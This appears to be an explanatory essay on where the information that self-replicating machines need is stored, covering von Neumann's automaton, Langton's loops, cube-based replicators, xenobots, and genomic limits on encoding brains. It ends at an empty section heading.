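# Pre-specified and learned information in self-replicating machines

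## What information does a machine need to copy itself?

A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself from materials in its surroundings. Programs that copy themselves have run on computers since the 1950s, but most work on physical machines is still at the stage of concepts and prototypes, according to *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the idea. Engineers have proposed such machines mainly for places that are hard to reach, such as the Moon and the asteroids, where a single delivered machine could multiply into an industry.

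The wider term *replicator* covers any machine or other structure that, in a suitable environment, brings about copies of itself. The definition includes the environment because, as Taylor and Dorin point out, a copy always results from a structure and its surroundings acting together.

A replicator needs information about what to build and how to act. Designers can fix this information before they release the machine (*pre-specified information*), or let the machine or its descendants acquire some of it later, through learning or selection among variants (*acquired information*). Organisms depend on both. Engineers can choose for machines, and they disagree about the choice. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, plan a replicator for the Moon and would give up learning and evolution to keep it under control. Other researchers want replicators to evolve, hoping to get machines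 more capable than any that people could design.

### The regress

According to one old argument, no machine can copy itself. To build a duplicate, a machine would need a description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, collects several arguments of this sort in its section *Theoretical Background*. In one variant, the machine has no description and inspects itself instead, but the inspecting part cannot inspect itself. The study's answer is that a machine could have several inspecting parts that share the work. Another argument is that machines only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car,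 but no number of cars will make an assembly line.

The mathematician John von Neumann took this last complaint seriously. In his 1949 lectures, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966, edited by Arthur Burks), he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than its products, since it must hold a full description of the product and rules for making it. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over evolutionary time.

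He also calculated how large a machine's plan of itself would be. In his later model, a machine is a pattern on a grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. A machine that fits in a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high has at most αβ cells. A plan that lists the state of every cell needs αβ entries and six more numbers for the rectangle's size and position, with a punctuation mark after each one. That takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells, more than twice as many as the machine has, so the plan cannot fit inside it.

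### Von Neumann's scheme

If a machine's instructions for copying itself had to describe the instructions as well as the machine, the description would never end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the instructions, which he imagined as a tape, describe only the machine. A separate device copies the tape without interpreting it.

In the version he gave in his lectures, the machine floats among loose parts. Write φ(X) for the tape that describes some machine X. The constructor, A, reads φ(X), picks up the parts it needs and assembles X, using up the tape as it goes. The copier, B, takes any tape and produces two identical ones. The controller, C, switches A and B on at the right times, joins their products and cuts them loose. Reproduction begins when the tape happens to describe A, B and C themselves:

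- At the start there is one machine with its tape: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
- C switches on B, which turns the one tape into two: (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
- C switches on A, which builds a new machine and destroys one tape in doing so: (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).
- C attaches the remaining tape to the new machine and releases it.

The parent ends up without a tape, but Burks remarks that if B makes three copies instead of two, parent and offspring each finish with one and can both reproduce again. In the grid model, where A can read a tape without destroying it, von Neumann reversed the order, so that A builds first and B copies afterwards. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the machine doesn't need a duplicate set of instructions at the outset, because a copying routine wired into it would do. The scheme does need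 to use the tape in two ways, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of marks to copy without interpreting them.

A, B and C work for any X, and von Neumann defined them before he chose an X that refers to them, so the reasoning is not circular.

Neither the constructor A nor the copier B can reproduce alone. Given the tape φ(A), A builds a second constructor, but the new one has no tape and so can build nothing. Given φ(B), B produces more tape but no machine to read it. C creates nothing, so only the three together can reproduce. The complaint about assembly lines fails because B has a fixed size yet can copy a tape of any length, which lets a machine pass on a description far larger than its copier.

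Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, the controller to the molecules that switch genes on and off, and the tape to DNA. They warn that cells include further complexities. Von Neumann proposed the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA (Rocha 2025, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, university lecture notes).

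### Copying the tape or copying the body

A machine could in principle copy itself without a tape by examining its own body and building what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would be difficult in practice because, to identify a part, the copier must stimulate it and watch the reaction. In a working machine, this may set off other parts and change the original during the inspection, whereas a tape does not change while the copier reads it. He also thought that complete self-examination would probably lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference.

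*Theoretical Background* describes a scheme, published by Richard Laing in 1976, in which a machine copies itself by inspecting its own body. The machine first builds a small analyser, which moves over the machine's body and reports the type and position of every part. The machine then builds a duplicate from this report. The NASA team still preferred a description stored on tape for real machines, because it is simpler.

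The two methods differ in what the offspring inherit. Rocha stresses that when a machine copies itself from a tape, only changes to the tape reach the next generation. A machine that copies itself by inspection passes on its body as it is at that moment, including any repairs, damage or modifications. If learning has altered the parent's body, the offspring also inherit what the parent learned, which is called *Lamarckian inheritance*.

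Von Neumann saw that tape-based machines could do something similar. He wrote that one could easily add devices that rewrite the machine's description of itself in response to what has happened to it, though he thought the idea needed much more work.

### Four places for the information

Von Neumann stored a complete description in the machine. The information could also come from outside the machine, be contained in its parts and the laws of physics, or be acquired after release.

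*Stored in the machine.* Freitas and Merkle put von Neumann's designs, NASA's lunar factories of 1980 and all living things in this class because, they say, each carries a complete set of plans. Von Neumann was less sure about living things. He argued that a gene acts only inside another organism, so it may need to supply only "a few cues for a few alternatives".

In a *broadcast architecture*, the replicators store no instructions and receive each one from an outside controller. One computer can direct many simple constructors at once with elementary commands. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. The constructors can be small, and operators can redirect them quickly. The constructors also cannot work alone, which Freitas and Merkle regard as a safety advantage. The design needs as much information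 as one with stored instructions, but most of it sits in a computer under human control. Freitas and Merkle see the same arrangement inside the cell, where the nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. A ribosome receives from outside the instructions that its cell stores, so how one classifies a system depends on where one draws the boundary of the replicator.

*Built into the parts and physical laws.* A machine needs only a short instruction tape if its parts can already perform complex functions. The NASA team imagined a robot that is complete except for one fuse. It "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another such robot, which takes almost no instructions. Von Neumann warned that a theorist who chooses parts this capable has defined the problem away, while one who starts from single atoms will get lost in physics unrelated to reproduction. He settled on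 roughly a dozen simple kinds of part, such as girders, switches and muscles, and admitted that he chose them by common sense.

A gene specifies only the order of the amino acids in a protein, Rocha explains, and the chain then folds into a shape that gives the protein its function without further instruction. In computer worlds, the surroundings can supply even more. In Tierra, a system in which short programs copy themselves in a computer's memory, the operating system performs most of the functions of the constructor (A) and the controller (C). Taylor concludes in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that a Tierra program corresponds to a tape that describes only the copier (B) and whatever else the program does. Because no tape describes A, the rules for reading tapes can never evolve.

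The information a machine needs also depends on the materials available to it. Von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made, whereas a machine on the Moon would have to make them from rock. *Closure* is the degree to which a replicator can make its own parts and gather its own materials. A machine with high closure needs instructions for mining, refining and manufacture as well as for assembly.

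Information acquired after release can enter a single machine or a whole line of descent. *Lifetime learning* is a change in one machine's behaviour caused by its own experience. *Evolution* is a change in a population through inherited variation and differences in reproduction. A robot that learns to avoid a crater is an example of lifetime learning. If copying errors in some robots' tapes make them better at avoiding craters, and these robots leave more offspring, the population evolves even though no robot has learned anything.

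Ellery and Eiben treat ruling out learning and ruling out evolution as independent design decisions. An artificial neural network controls each of their lunar machines, and the network's behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its units. To rule out learning, they would train the weights beforehand and then fix them. To rule out evolution, they would protect the copied instructions with codes that detect and correct errors. This raises *copying fidelity*, the probability that a machine copies its description without error. They concede that circuits made on the Moon will vary a little, so even with fixed weights each network may need some adjustment after manufacture. They also consider *centralised reproduction*, in which new machines can come only from a facility that people control.

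### Blueprints and recipes

Biologists distinguish the *genotype*, the inherited description, from the *phenotype*, the body and behaviour that develop from it. The description can be a *blueprint*, which sets out the finished parts and their positions, or a *recipe*, which sets out the steps for building them.

In his lectures, von Neumann recommended the recipe, at least to begin with. For the grid model, he chose something closer to a blueprint, a list of the state each cell should have when construction ends.

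The form of the description affects how much a copying error can change. Under a strict blueprint, an error in one entry alters one part. Under a recipe, Taylor explains, an error in an early step can reshape the whole body, while an error in a late step may only adjust a detail. A recipe therefore allows both large and small variations, so the form of the description affects *evolvability*, a replicator's capacity to produce variants that still reproduce and on which selection can act. Taylor places an ordinary computer program between a blueprint and a recipe, because it contains loops and branches but changing one instruction usually has a fairly small effect.

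### Three kinds of replicator

Taylor and Dorin sort replicators by what their designers want from them. A *standard-replicator* only has to make faithful copies of itself. An *evo-replicator* can also evolve, and its designers hope it will acquire abilities they did not give it. A *maker-replicator* manufactures other goods as well as copies of itself. Designers of maker-replicators usually regard evolution as a danger, because they could lose control of the machines.

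Von Neumann's design is both an evo-replicator and a maker-replicator. He wanted extremely complex machines that could work on hard scientific and engineering problems. Taylor and Dorin argue in *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, that he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a means to that end. Copying alone did not interest him much. A growing crystal also makes more of itself, but this isn't usually considered reproduction in the full sense. He therefore proposed that self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo mutations that offspring inherit.

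Von Neumann allowed for heritable mutations by adding to the tape a description of another machine, D, which can be anything. A machine with the tape φ(A + B + C + D) builds a copy of itself and a D. If a random change alters the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring carries a modified device, D′. Its constructor, copier and controller are intact, so it still reproduces and passes D′ on. He thought that most random changes would probably be lethal, but that some would not.

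He also conjectured that machines below some minimum number of parts can only make machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make more complicated ones. He guessed that this threshold was in the millions. He set out to answer his questions about construction and self-reproduction rigorously, but he left only a few remarks on evolution, partly because he had no exact definition of the "efficiency" that was supposed to increase.

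A machine can therefore have complete instructions for copying itself and still change from one generation to the next. Von Neumann's tape contains all the information the constructor needs, and he chose the design because a chance alteration to the tape could be inherited. To keep every generation the same, a designer has to add something von Neumann left out, such as Ellery and Eiben's error-correcting codes.

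## How much of the information is in the machine, and how much in its surroundings?

Von Neumann's tape describes his whole automaton, but the tape and automaton would not work on a grid whose cells followed different rules. The rules determine what happens when a signal reaches the end of a path, and the tape does not contain them. Every replicator depends on its surroundings. A bacterium relies on the chemistry that makes DNA bases pair, and a factory on the Moon would rely on sunlight and ore.

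In *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of their history, Taylor and Dorin write that a machine can be simpler if it relies more on the laws of physics to do the work. The trade-off is that a machine that controls more of the process itself, though more complex, can potentially reproduce in a wider variety of environments.

This is a general observation about the designs reviewed, not a theorem, and von Neumann's automaton fits it only partly. The automaton is very complex and directs nearly every step of its own reproduction, yet it works under only one set of cell rules and needs empty space around it. Its complexity instead lets it build any machine that can be described to it on a tape.

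### From implicit to explicit

Taylor ranks replicators by how much of the reproduction procedure they carry themselves. His scale runs from *explicit*, where the replicator encodes the procedure, to *implicit*, where copying results from the laws of its world.

The simplest implicit case is a grid of cells in state 0 or 1, with the rule that a 0 turns into a 1 if a neighbour is a 1. A single 1 soon fills the grid, although it has no parts and no instructions. In the 1950s, the mathematician Nils Barricelli used a slightly richer system, a row of cells holding whole numbers that reproduced according to the system's rules and sometimes mutated. Barricelli himself acknowledged the drawback that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers" (quoted by Taylor in *Creativity in Evolution*).

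In the same decade, the geneticist Lionel Penrose built physical replicators out of blocks with hooks. Loose blocks stay separate when shaken together, but if a joined pair is already among them, other blocks hook up in the same arrangement. The pair supplies only that arrangement. The blocks' shapes determine how they can join, the shaking provides the energy, and the experimenter provides the blocks, so Penrose's replicators belong near the implicit end.

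Von Neumann's automaton is at the explicit end of the range, because its tape describes all its working parts and the grid supplies only the basic behaviour of single cells. Tierra's programs are between the two ends, because they carry only their own copying routine.

Replicators that rank high on this scale are not better in every respect. Taylor ranks heredity on a separate scale, from replicators that can exist in only a few reproducing forms to those that can exist in an unlimited number. Penrose's most complicated designs could copy chains of any length, so they could carry any amount of information, even though physics did the copying. Similarly, Freitas and Merkle report Taylor's view that enzymes will copy a DNA molecule whatever its sequence, because the copying procedure is in the enzymes and the chemistry, not in the strand. When a replicator carries more of the procedure itself,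 mutations can break more of it. A whole cell, for example, directs its own reproduction, and some mutations stop it from reproducing at all.

Taylor and Dorin point out an advantage of carrying the procedure, which is that the tape's language could itself evolve. This is possible in von Neumann's automaton because it includes its own interpreter and a description of that interpreter. In Penrose's and Barricelli's systems, fixed laws determine what a sequence does.

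### Langton's loop

In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (1984), Christopher Langton asked how simple a replicator could be without being trivial. Theorists had usually excluded trivial cases by requiring that a replicator be able to build any machine, as von Neumann's can. Langton objected that this requirement also excludes every known organism. He proposed instead that a replicator must direct its own copying and, like von Neumann's, use its stored information both as instructions and as data.

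His example is a square loop on a grid whose cells have eight possible states. A channel one cell wide runs around the loop between two walls, and a string of signals circulates in it. An arm branches off at one corner. Reproduction then goes as follows:

- When a signal reaches the branch, it splits into two identical signals. One continues around the loop and the other travels down the arm.
- At the tip of the arm, the signals act as instructions. Six of them lengthen the arm by one cell each, and two more make it turn left.
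- The signals go around the loop four times, and each time the arm gains one side and one corner of a new square.
- When the arm meets itself, signals collide at the new junction. The collision produces further signals that cut the two loops apart and start a new arm on each.

After 151 time steps there are two identical loops. The original loop and its arm fit in a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells, whereas von Neumann's machine takes up many tens of thousands of cells.

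Langton achieved this economy partly by changing the grid's rules. He started from a design by Edgar Codd, who had reduced von Neumann's 29 cell states to eight. Under Codd's rules, the instruction to lengthen an arm by one cell is six cells long, so a loop cannot hold the instructions for another loop of its own size. A square loop needs only a quarter of the instructions, because the same ones can be used for all four sides, but these were still too long to fit. Langton therefore rewrote the rules so that one signal does what had taken two, a left turn takes two signals instead of four, and signals can follow each other more closely. He wrote that this made each signal more powerful but the signals as a whole less general.

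The loop needs only eight signals, but Langton's table of rules has 219 entries, not counting rotated versions of the same case. Much of the information a loop needs to reproduce is in that table. Langton placed his loops in the middle of a scale of complexity, between the simplest copying chemistry and von Neumann's machine, and they also belong somewhere in the middle of Taylor's scale.

Taylor thinks this line of work answers a different question from von Neumann's. Researchers who followed von Neumann tried to separate trivial from genuine self-reproduction by asking how explicit the procedure is, whereas von Neumann required that offspring be able to inherit mutations.

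### Instructions in the parts

Two designs for machines made of blocks show how much a description can shrink when the parts are more capable. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (Lano, 2023) describes a design for a replicator made of small cubes. Some cubes are inert, some expand and contract to push others, and some glue their neighbours together. One of the replicator's machines, the Builder, assembled structures by following a tape. In a later version it filled a block of 4 by 5 by 7 cubes, and the tape had to account for all 140 positions.

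*Self-Folding Self-Replication* (Lano, 2024) then added hinge cubes, which bend by 90 degrees some time after being glued into a chain, and cubes that rotate the direction of the next bend. A chain of 27 cubes now folds into a working Builder. Its description is about a fifth as long as before because, Lano explains, the tape now describes a line instead of a volume. Lano could also leave the Builder out of the replicator, because chains that fold themselves don't need a machine to arrange their parts in space.

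The shorter tape works only with a supply of cubes that bend at the right time and by the right amount. In his designs, Lano assumes these cubes are available, just as Penrose assumed his blocks were.

### Counting the bits

The biologist Antony Jose tried to quantify the information in a self-replicating machine. In *A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019), Jose measured the capacity of the parts of a computer implementation of von Neumann's automaton. A message that is one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits.

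The tape has 145,315 parts, each in one of two states, so it can hold at most 145,315 bits. The rest of the machine has 6,329 parts, each in one of 32 states. That is five bits per part, so the rest of the machine can hold at most 5 × 6,329 = 31,645 bits. On these figures, the tape can hold more than four times as much information as the rest of the machine.

Both numbers are upper limits. The tape is probably much longer than it needs to be, because it has about 23 parts for every part of the machine, and five bits are enough to name a part's state. Adding the two numbers would count some information twice, because the tape describes the machine.

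Jose lists a third store, the machine's shape, and calls its information incalculably large. Calculating it would require knowing all the shapes from which this one was chosen. He compares it to the information that organisms have accumulated since before the origin of life, which depends on environments that no longer exist. One can get a finite answer by fixing a rectangle in advance and recording the state of every cell in it, including the empty ones, as von Neumann did for his plan, but that answer depends on the rectangle.

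The three stores do not include the rules of the grid. In von Neumann's grid, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. With 32 states there are 32⁵ possible combinations, about 33.6 million, so a table that gave a five-bit result for each would take up about 168 million bits, more than a thousand times the capacity of the tape. The actual rules contain far less information than this, because they are regular enough for people to write them down in much less space. Locating a replicator's information therefore requires measuring how much each part actually holds, whereas counting parts and states only measures capacity.

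### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount.

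Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs one object given another as input. For von Neumann's automaton, the conditional complexity of the machine given its tape and the rules should be small, because the program only has to decode the tape, and the decoder stays the same size however large the machine is.

### Doubrovinski's test

The biologist Konstantin Doubrovinski used this measure in November 2026 to separate objects that reproduce themselves from objects that their surroundings copy. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, starts from an old biological distinction between heritable changes and changes to the body. In von Neumann's automaton, offspring inherit changes to the tape but not damage to the machine, because the parent builds their machines from the tape. (A badly damaged parent has no offspring at all,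 so it passes on nothing either.)

He uses this difference to define the two parts. An object's *code* is the part where most random changes show up in the offspring. Its *machine* is the part where most random changes leave almost no trace there. An object reproduces itself if it meets four conditions:

1. It gives rise to an unlimited number of separate copies.
2. One can divide it into a code and a machine in the sense just given.
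3. The machine can be worked out from the code with little extra information.
4. The code stops multiplying when someone removes the machine.

The spreading 1s fail the first condition because they form a growing patch and never separate into distinct copies. The fourth condition is meant to exclude a stranger case, in which each cell on a grid adds up the states of its four neighbours and becomes 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Under this rule, any pattern, however complicated, eventually appears in four copies, later in sixteen, and so on without limit. The pattern contributes nothing to the copying, since if one erases part of it, the grid copies what is left.

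Langton's loop would probably have trouble meeting the second condition. Most random changes to its eight signals would leave no closed loop for the altered signals to circulate in, so no offspring would inherit the change.

Doubrovinski proves that no observer can apply the test just by watching. Imagine two worlds in which an object consists of a tape and a machine, and has two offspring. The offspring's machine is built from the tape in the first world and copied directly from the parent's machine in the second. If the first parent's machine matches its tape, both worlds produce the same family tree forever. Any quantity calculated from the record, including its Kolmogorov complexity, will therefore be the same for both. To tell the worlds apart, an observer has to change the parent's machine and look at the offspring, which will have the original machine in the first world and the changed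 one in the second.

A second example shows why the laws must be counted. Suppose that a world's rule contains a password of L bits, and that an object reproduces only if its machine is identical to the password. Only one in 2^L possible machines works. But the rule already contains the password, so a very short program can print the machine given the rule. Someone who ignored the rule and counted working machines would wrongly credit this machine with L bits of information about how to reproduce.

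Doubrovinski therefore measures a replicator's contribution as the complexity, given the rule, of the simplest machinery that could replace its own. If the rule copies any code that touches one special cell, the contribution is tiny, even when the code is long and complicated.

This measure has a weakness, because "try every machine until one reproduces" is also a short program. If such a search could reliably recognise a working machine, von Neumann's automaton would score almost nothing. Doubrovinski instead proposes measuring the length of the shortest proof that some machinery will keep producing copies forever. A search can confirm that a machine has made a thousand copies, but not that it will never stop, so searching does not shorten the proof.

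Doubrovinski conjectures that von Neumann's automaton passes the test but has not proved it. Von Neumann never specified every cell of the design, and later programmers who completed it extended his rules. A proof would require fixing one version and showing, among other things, that its descendants never collide. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the definitions and proofs at Doubrovinski's request.

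### Xenobots

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman et al., 2021) gives a physical example of a replicator that relies mostly on its surroundings. Kriegman and colleagues took stem cells from early embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and let them stick together in spheres of about 3,000 cells. Within days the spheres grew cilia (tiny beating hairs) and began to swim. Clusters like these are known as xenobots.

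The team put a group of xenobots in a dish 60 millimetres across with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells developed into new swimming xenobots, which could make piles of their own if the researchers added more loose cells. With spherical parents, this continued for at most two rounds. The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better shapes in simulation, and it found a C shape, which gathers cells like a snow plough. With C-shaped parents, the process lasted up to four rounds.

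The parents do contribute something, since changing their shape made the process last longer. But they pass on no description of themselves. The loose cells come from frog embryos and already have complete frog genomes, along with the ability to stick together and grow cilia. Altering the parents' DNA would not change the offspring's DNA, so Doubrovinski's test, if applied here, would find no code in the parents.

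The genome alone does not determine what develops. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a paper on living things as machines, points out that the same genome usually leads to a tadpole when it is in a frog egg, and to a xenobot when skin cells develop on their own.

### What "complete instructions" can mean

No replicator contains everything it needs to reproduce, so its instructions can be complete only relative to a stated environment. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called the external facilities a replicator needs its *Rahmen*, German for "frame". Taylor and Dorin use the term to explain that a replicator's minimum complexity depends on how complex those facilities are.

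For von Neumann's automaton, the statement would include the cell rules and enough empty grid. It could leave out materials and energy, because the automaton's world has no conservation law and new parts can be made from nothing. A physical version would have to collect and store materials and energy, repair itself and clear away waste, and it would face the problem of closure. Lano's stated assumptions are a practically unlimited supply of cubes, no gravity, and a source of energy for the cubes that move.

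Instructions that are complete in one environment can be incomplete in another. The xenobots stop replicating when nobody adds loose cells. Langton's loops are all built alike, but the first one has four offspring while each of its immediate offspring has only two, because neighbouring loops take up the space. A loop with no room left withdraws its arm, and its signals disappear one by one as they run into the blocked path. Predicting how many offspring a loop will have requires its eight signals, the 219 rules and a map of the loops around it.

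## Why do organisms inherit some information and acquire the rest?

Organisms inherit a description far too short to list every part of the body that grows from it. As Jose points out, a genome of L base pairs can hold at most 2L bits, because each position has one of four bases. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's capacity with the length of a list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every base were devoted to wiring, and the list omits each connection's strength.

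The genome of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its 302 neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of these connections would take only about 90,000 bits. The genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store the table 2,000 times. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely identical wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has more than 300 million times as many neurons.

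Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in a human brain. He calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck* and suspects that it is useful. A genome too small to record every detail can only pass on general rules for wiring a brain, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations.

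### From a short genome to a large brain

A rule can be much shorter than a list of what it produces. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. In real brains, molecules on the surfaces of cells help guide growing nerve fibres to their targets, so a rule about types of molecule can specify many connections. A genome can also encode a circuit once and use it many times. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, consists of many copies of one basic circuit.

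The figure of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is the length of a list of the brain's connections, not the amount of information a baby inherits. If rules generate a wiring diagram, its Kolmogorov complexity cannot be much greater than the combined length of the rules and a description of whatever carries them out. Any further detail in the brain must come from other sources, such as chance, the surroundings or experience.

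The surroundings of an organism's DNA include the rest of the egg. Jose counts the arrangement of molecules in this first cell as a second store of heritable information, alongside the DNA sequence. The sequence alone cannot determine this arrangement, since most types of cell in the human body have the same genome but differ. Nobody has measured how much information the arrangement holds.

Experience supplies details that vary from one individual to the next. When a rat pup first explores an open space, certain cells in its brain begin to respond to particular places, forming a map of the space. The rat is born with the tendency to form such maps, but what each map contains depends on where the rat is. Similarly, human babies can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

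Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and a colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs burrows like those of its own species. Humans, with their long childhoods, are an exception.

### Compressing artificial networks

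General rules explain how a genome can wire a large brain, but not how it can encode a skill as specific as building a web. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce an artificial neural network that performs a specific task before any training on it.

They used a large network to perform the task and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair generated the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one until its output resembled the trained connections, and generated a new large network from it. They then repeated the cycle, 500 times for a task of recognising handwritten digits.

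The table gives their results for recognising images. Compression is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the large network divided by the number in the small one. A network with random connections would score about 10% on either task.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
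| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated connections in the digit network reduced its score to chance, so the small network had captured the pattern of connections as well as their typical strengths. On the video game BeamRider, performance was nearly perfect from the start, even at 3,570-fold compression.

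The evidence for Zador's idea that a bottleneck selects for more general rules is mixed. Networks generated from the small description performed better at the start but did not learn any faster. A description made for digits made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than from a random start. But a description made for the colour pictures helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying the entire trained network did, despite having 92 times fewer parameters.

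The clearest benefit appeared in a simulated running animal. Networks trained in the ordinary way often moved it forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks generated from a description 4.9 times smaller ran normally from the first attempt. When gravity increased by 50%, they also adapted faster than direct copies of the ordinary networks, which first had to unlearn their odd methods.

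These experiments show that a short description can specify a network that does specific tasks without further training, but not that genomes encode brains in the same way. The compression was at most a few thousandfold, far less than the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation. Artificial networks are also wasteful, since engineers can often remove 90% of their connections with little loss in performance.

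In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) later tested networks on increasingly hard tasks. They built each network from identical modules, adding one each time the network had to remember one more digit of a sequence. Each module has 80 neurons, so every new module adds 80 × 80 = 6,400 connections from the module before it. The number of parameters grew with every module when the researchers trained these connections directly, but stayed nearly constant when they used a small network to generate them.

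Hamidi and colleagues then randomly disturbed the connections. With fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated networks kept working better than the directly trained ones. Generating the connections saved the fewest parameters at these sizes, so a designer might choose the method there for its robustness.

In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome were competent at their task 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. The grown networks could then adapt further by learning, which changed their connections during their lifetimes. The comparison is a little uncertain because only 65 of the random networks were competent and the two groups also had different distributions of connection strengths.

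### Do genes have a special role?

These calculations treat the genome as the main store of inherited information, but philosophers and biologists disagree about whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) traces part of the dispute to Francis Crick, who wrote in 1958 that "information" cannot pass from protein back to DNA. Crick meant only the order of the units in a molecule, but others took him to mean that genes contain instructions for the whole organism. Richard Dawkins, watching willow seeds fall, wrote that it was "raining instructions" and insisted that this was not a metaphor.

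Supporters of *developmental systems theory* reject this picture. The theory grew out of Susan Oyama's book *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), and Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed it further. Supporters argue that an organism develops from many resources, including genes, the contents of the egg and the environment, and that none is privileged in every case. On this view, a whole cycle of development recurs from one generation to the next. Some supporters conclude that all these resources carry information, while others would drop the idea of information altogether.

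Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison accept that genes have no privileged role in building a body, but they think information is still central to evolution. In their view, some resources carry information because they are adapted to make offspring resemble their parents. Genes carry information in this way, and so can a burrow that generations of animals reuse. Gravity also affects every generation, but nothing copies it. John Maynard Smith argued that biologists' ordinary talk of genetic information is good enough without a formal theory.

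According to the encyclopedia, it is most likely that no existing theory of information captures what biologists mean by the word. But the argument about capacity requires only that a sequence of a given length can have a limited number of forms, which nobody in the dispute denies. Developmental systems theory helps explain how such a short sequence can be enough, because a genome can omit anything that the egg and the environment reliably supply.

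### When learning pays

An animal that can do something at birth has an advantage over one that has to learn it. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One begins life at 98% of its adult performance, while the other begins at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. If they are otherwise alike, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and it can reproduce sooner. Learning also takes energy and involves mistakes. Even the ability to learn seems to trade off against other traits. When experimenters bred fruit flies to tolerate poor food as larvae, the flies also became worse at learning.

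Learning can still be worthwhile if the environment changes. As an illustration, suppose that the best behaviour brings a benefit of 1 per generation and any other brings nothing. In each generation, there is a probability c that the environment changes permanently, making a different behaviour best. Learners always find the best behaviour, but learning uses up a share k of the benefit, so they receive 1 − k.

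Suppose a fixed behaviour is right at the start, and each generation has a probability c of bringing a change that makes it wrong. The behaviour is still right after n generations with probability (1 − c)ⁿ, which is also its expected benefit if being right is worth 1. Learning is worth 1 − k, where k is what is lost by having to learn, so it does better once (1 − c)ⁿ is less than 1 − k. If c = 0.05 and k = 0.2, the fixed behaviour is worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 after four generations, slightly more than learning's 0.8, but only 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 after five. If c were 0.01, learning would not do better until the 23rd generation.

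Selection can correct inherited behaviour that has become wrong. Suppose the correction always arrives r generations after a change. The inherited behaviour is then right whenever there has been no change in the last r generations, which has probability (1 − c)ʳ. With the same numbers, inheritance beats learning if corrections take four generations or fewer, and loses otherwise.

The model leaves out a lot, including that learners sometimes learn the wrong thing and that an environment can change several times within one life. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to whether learning evolves. They add that theorists mean different things by "change", and that comparisons between living species require assumptions about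 their past that nobody can check.

### Breeding flies that learn

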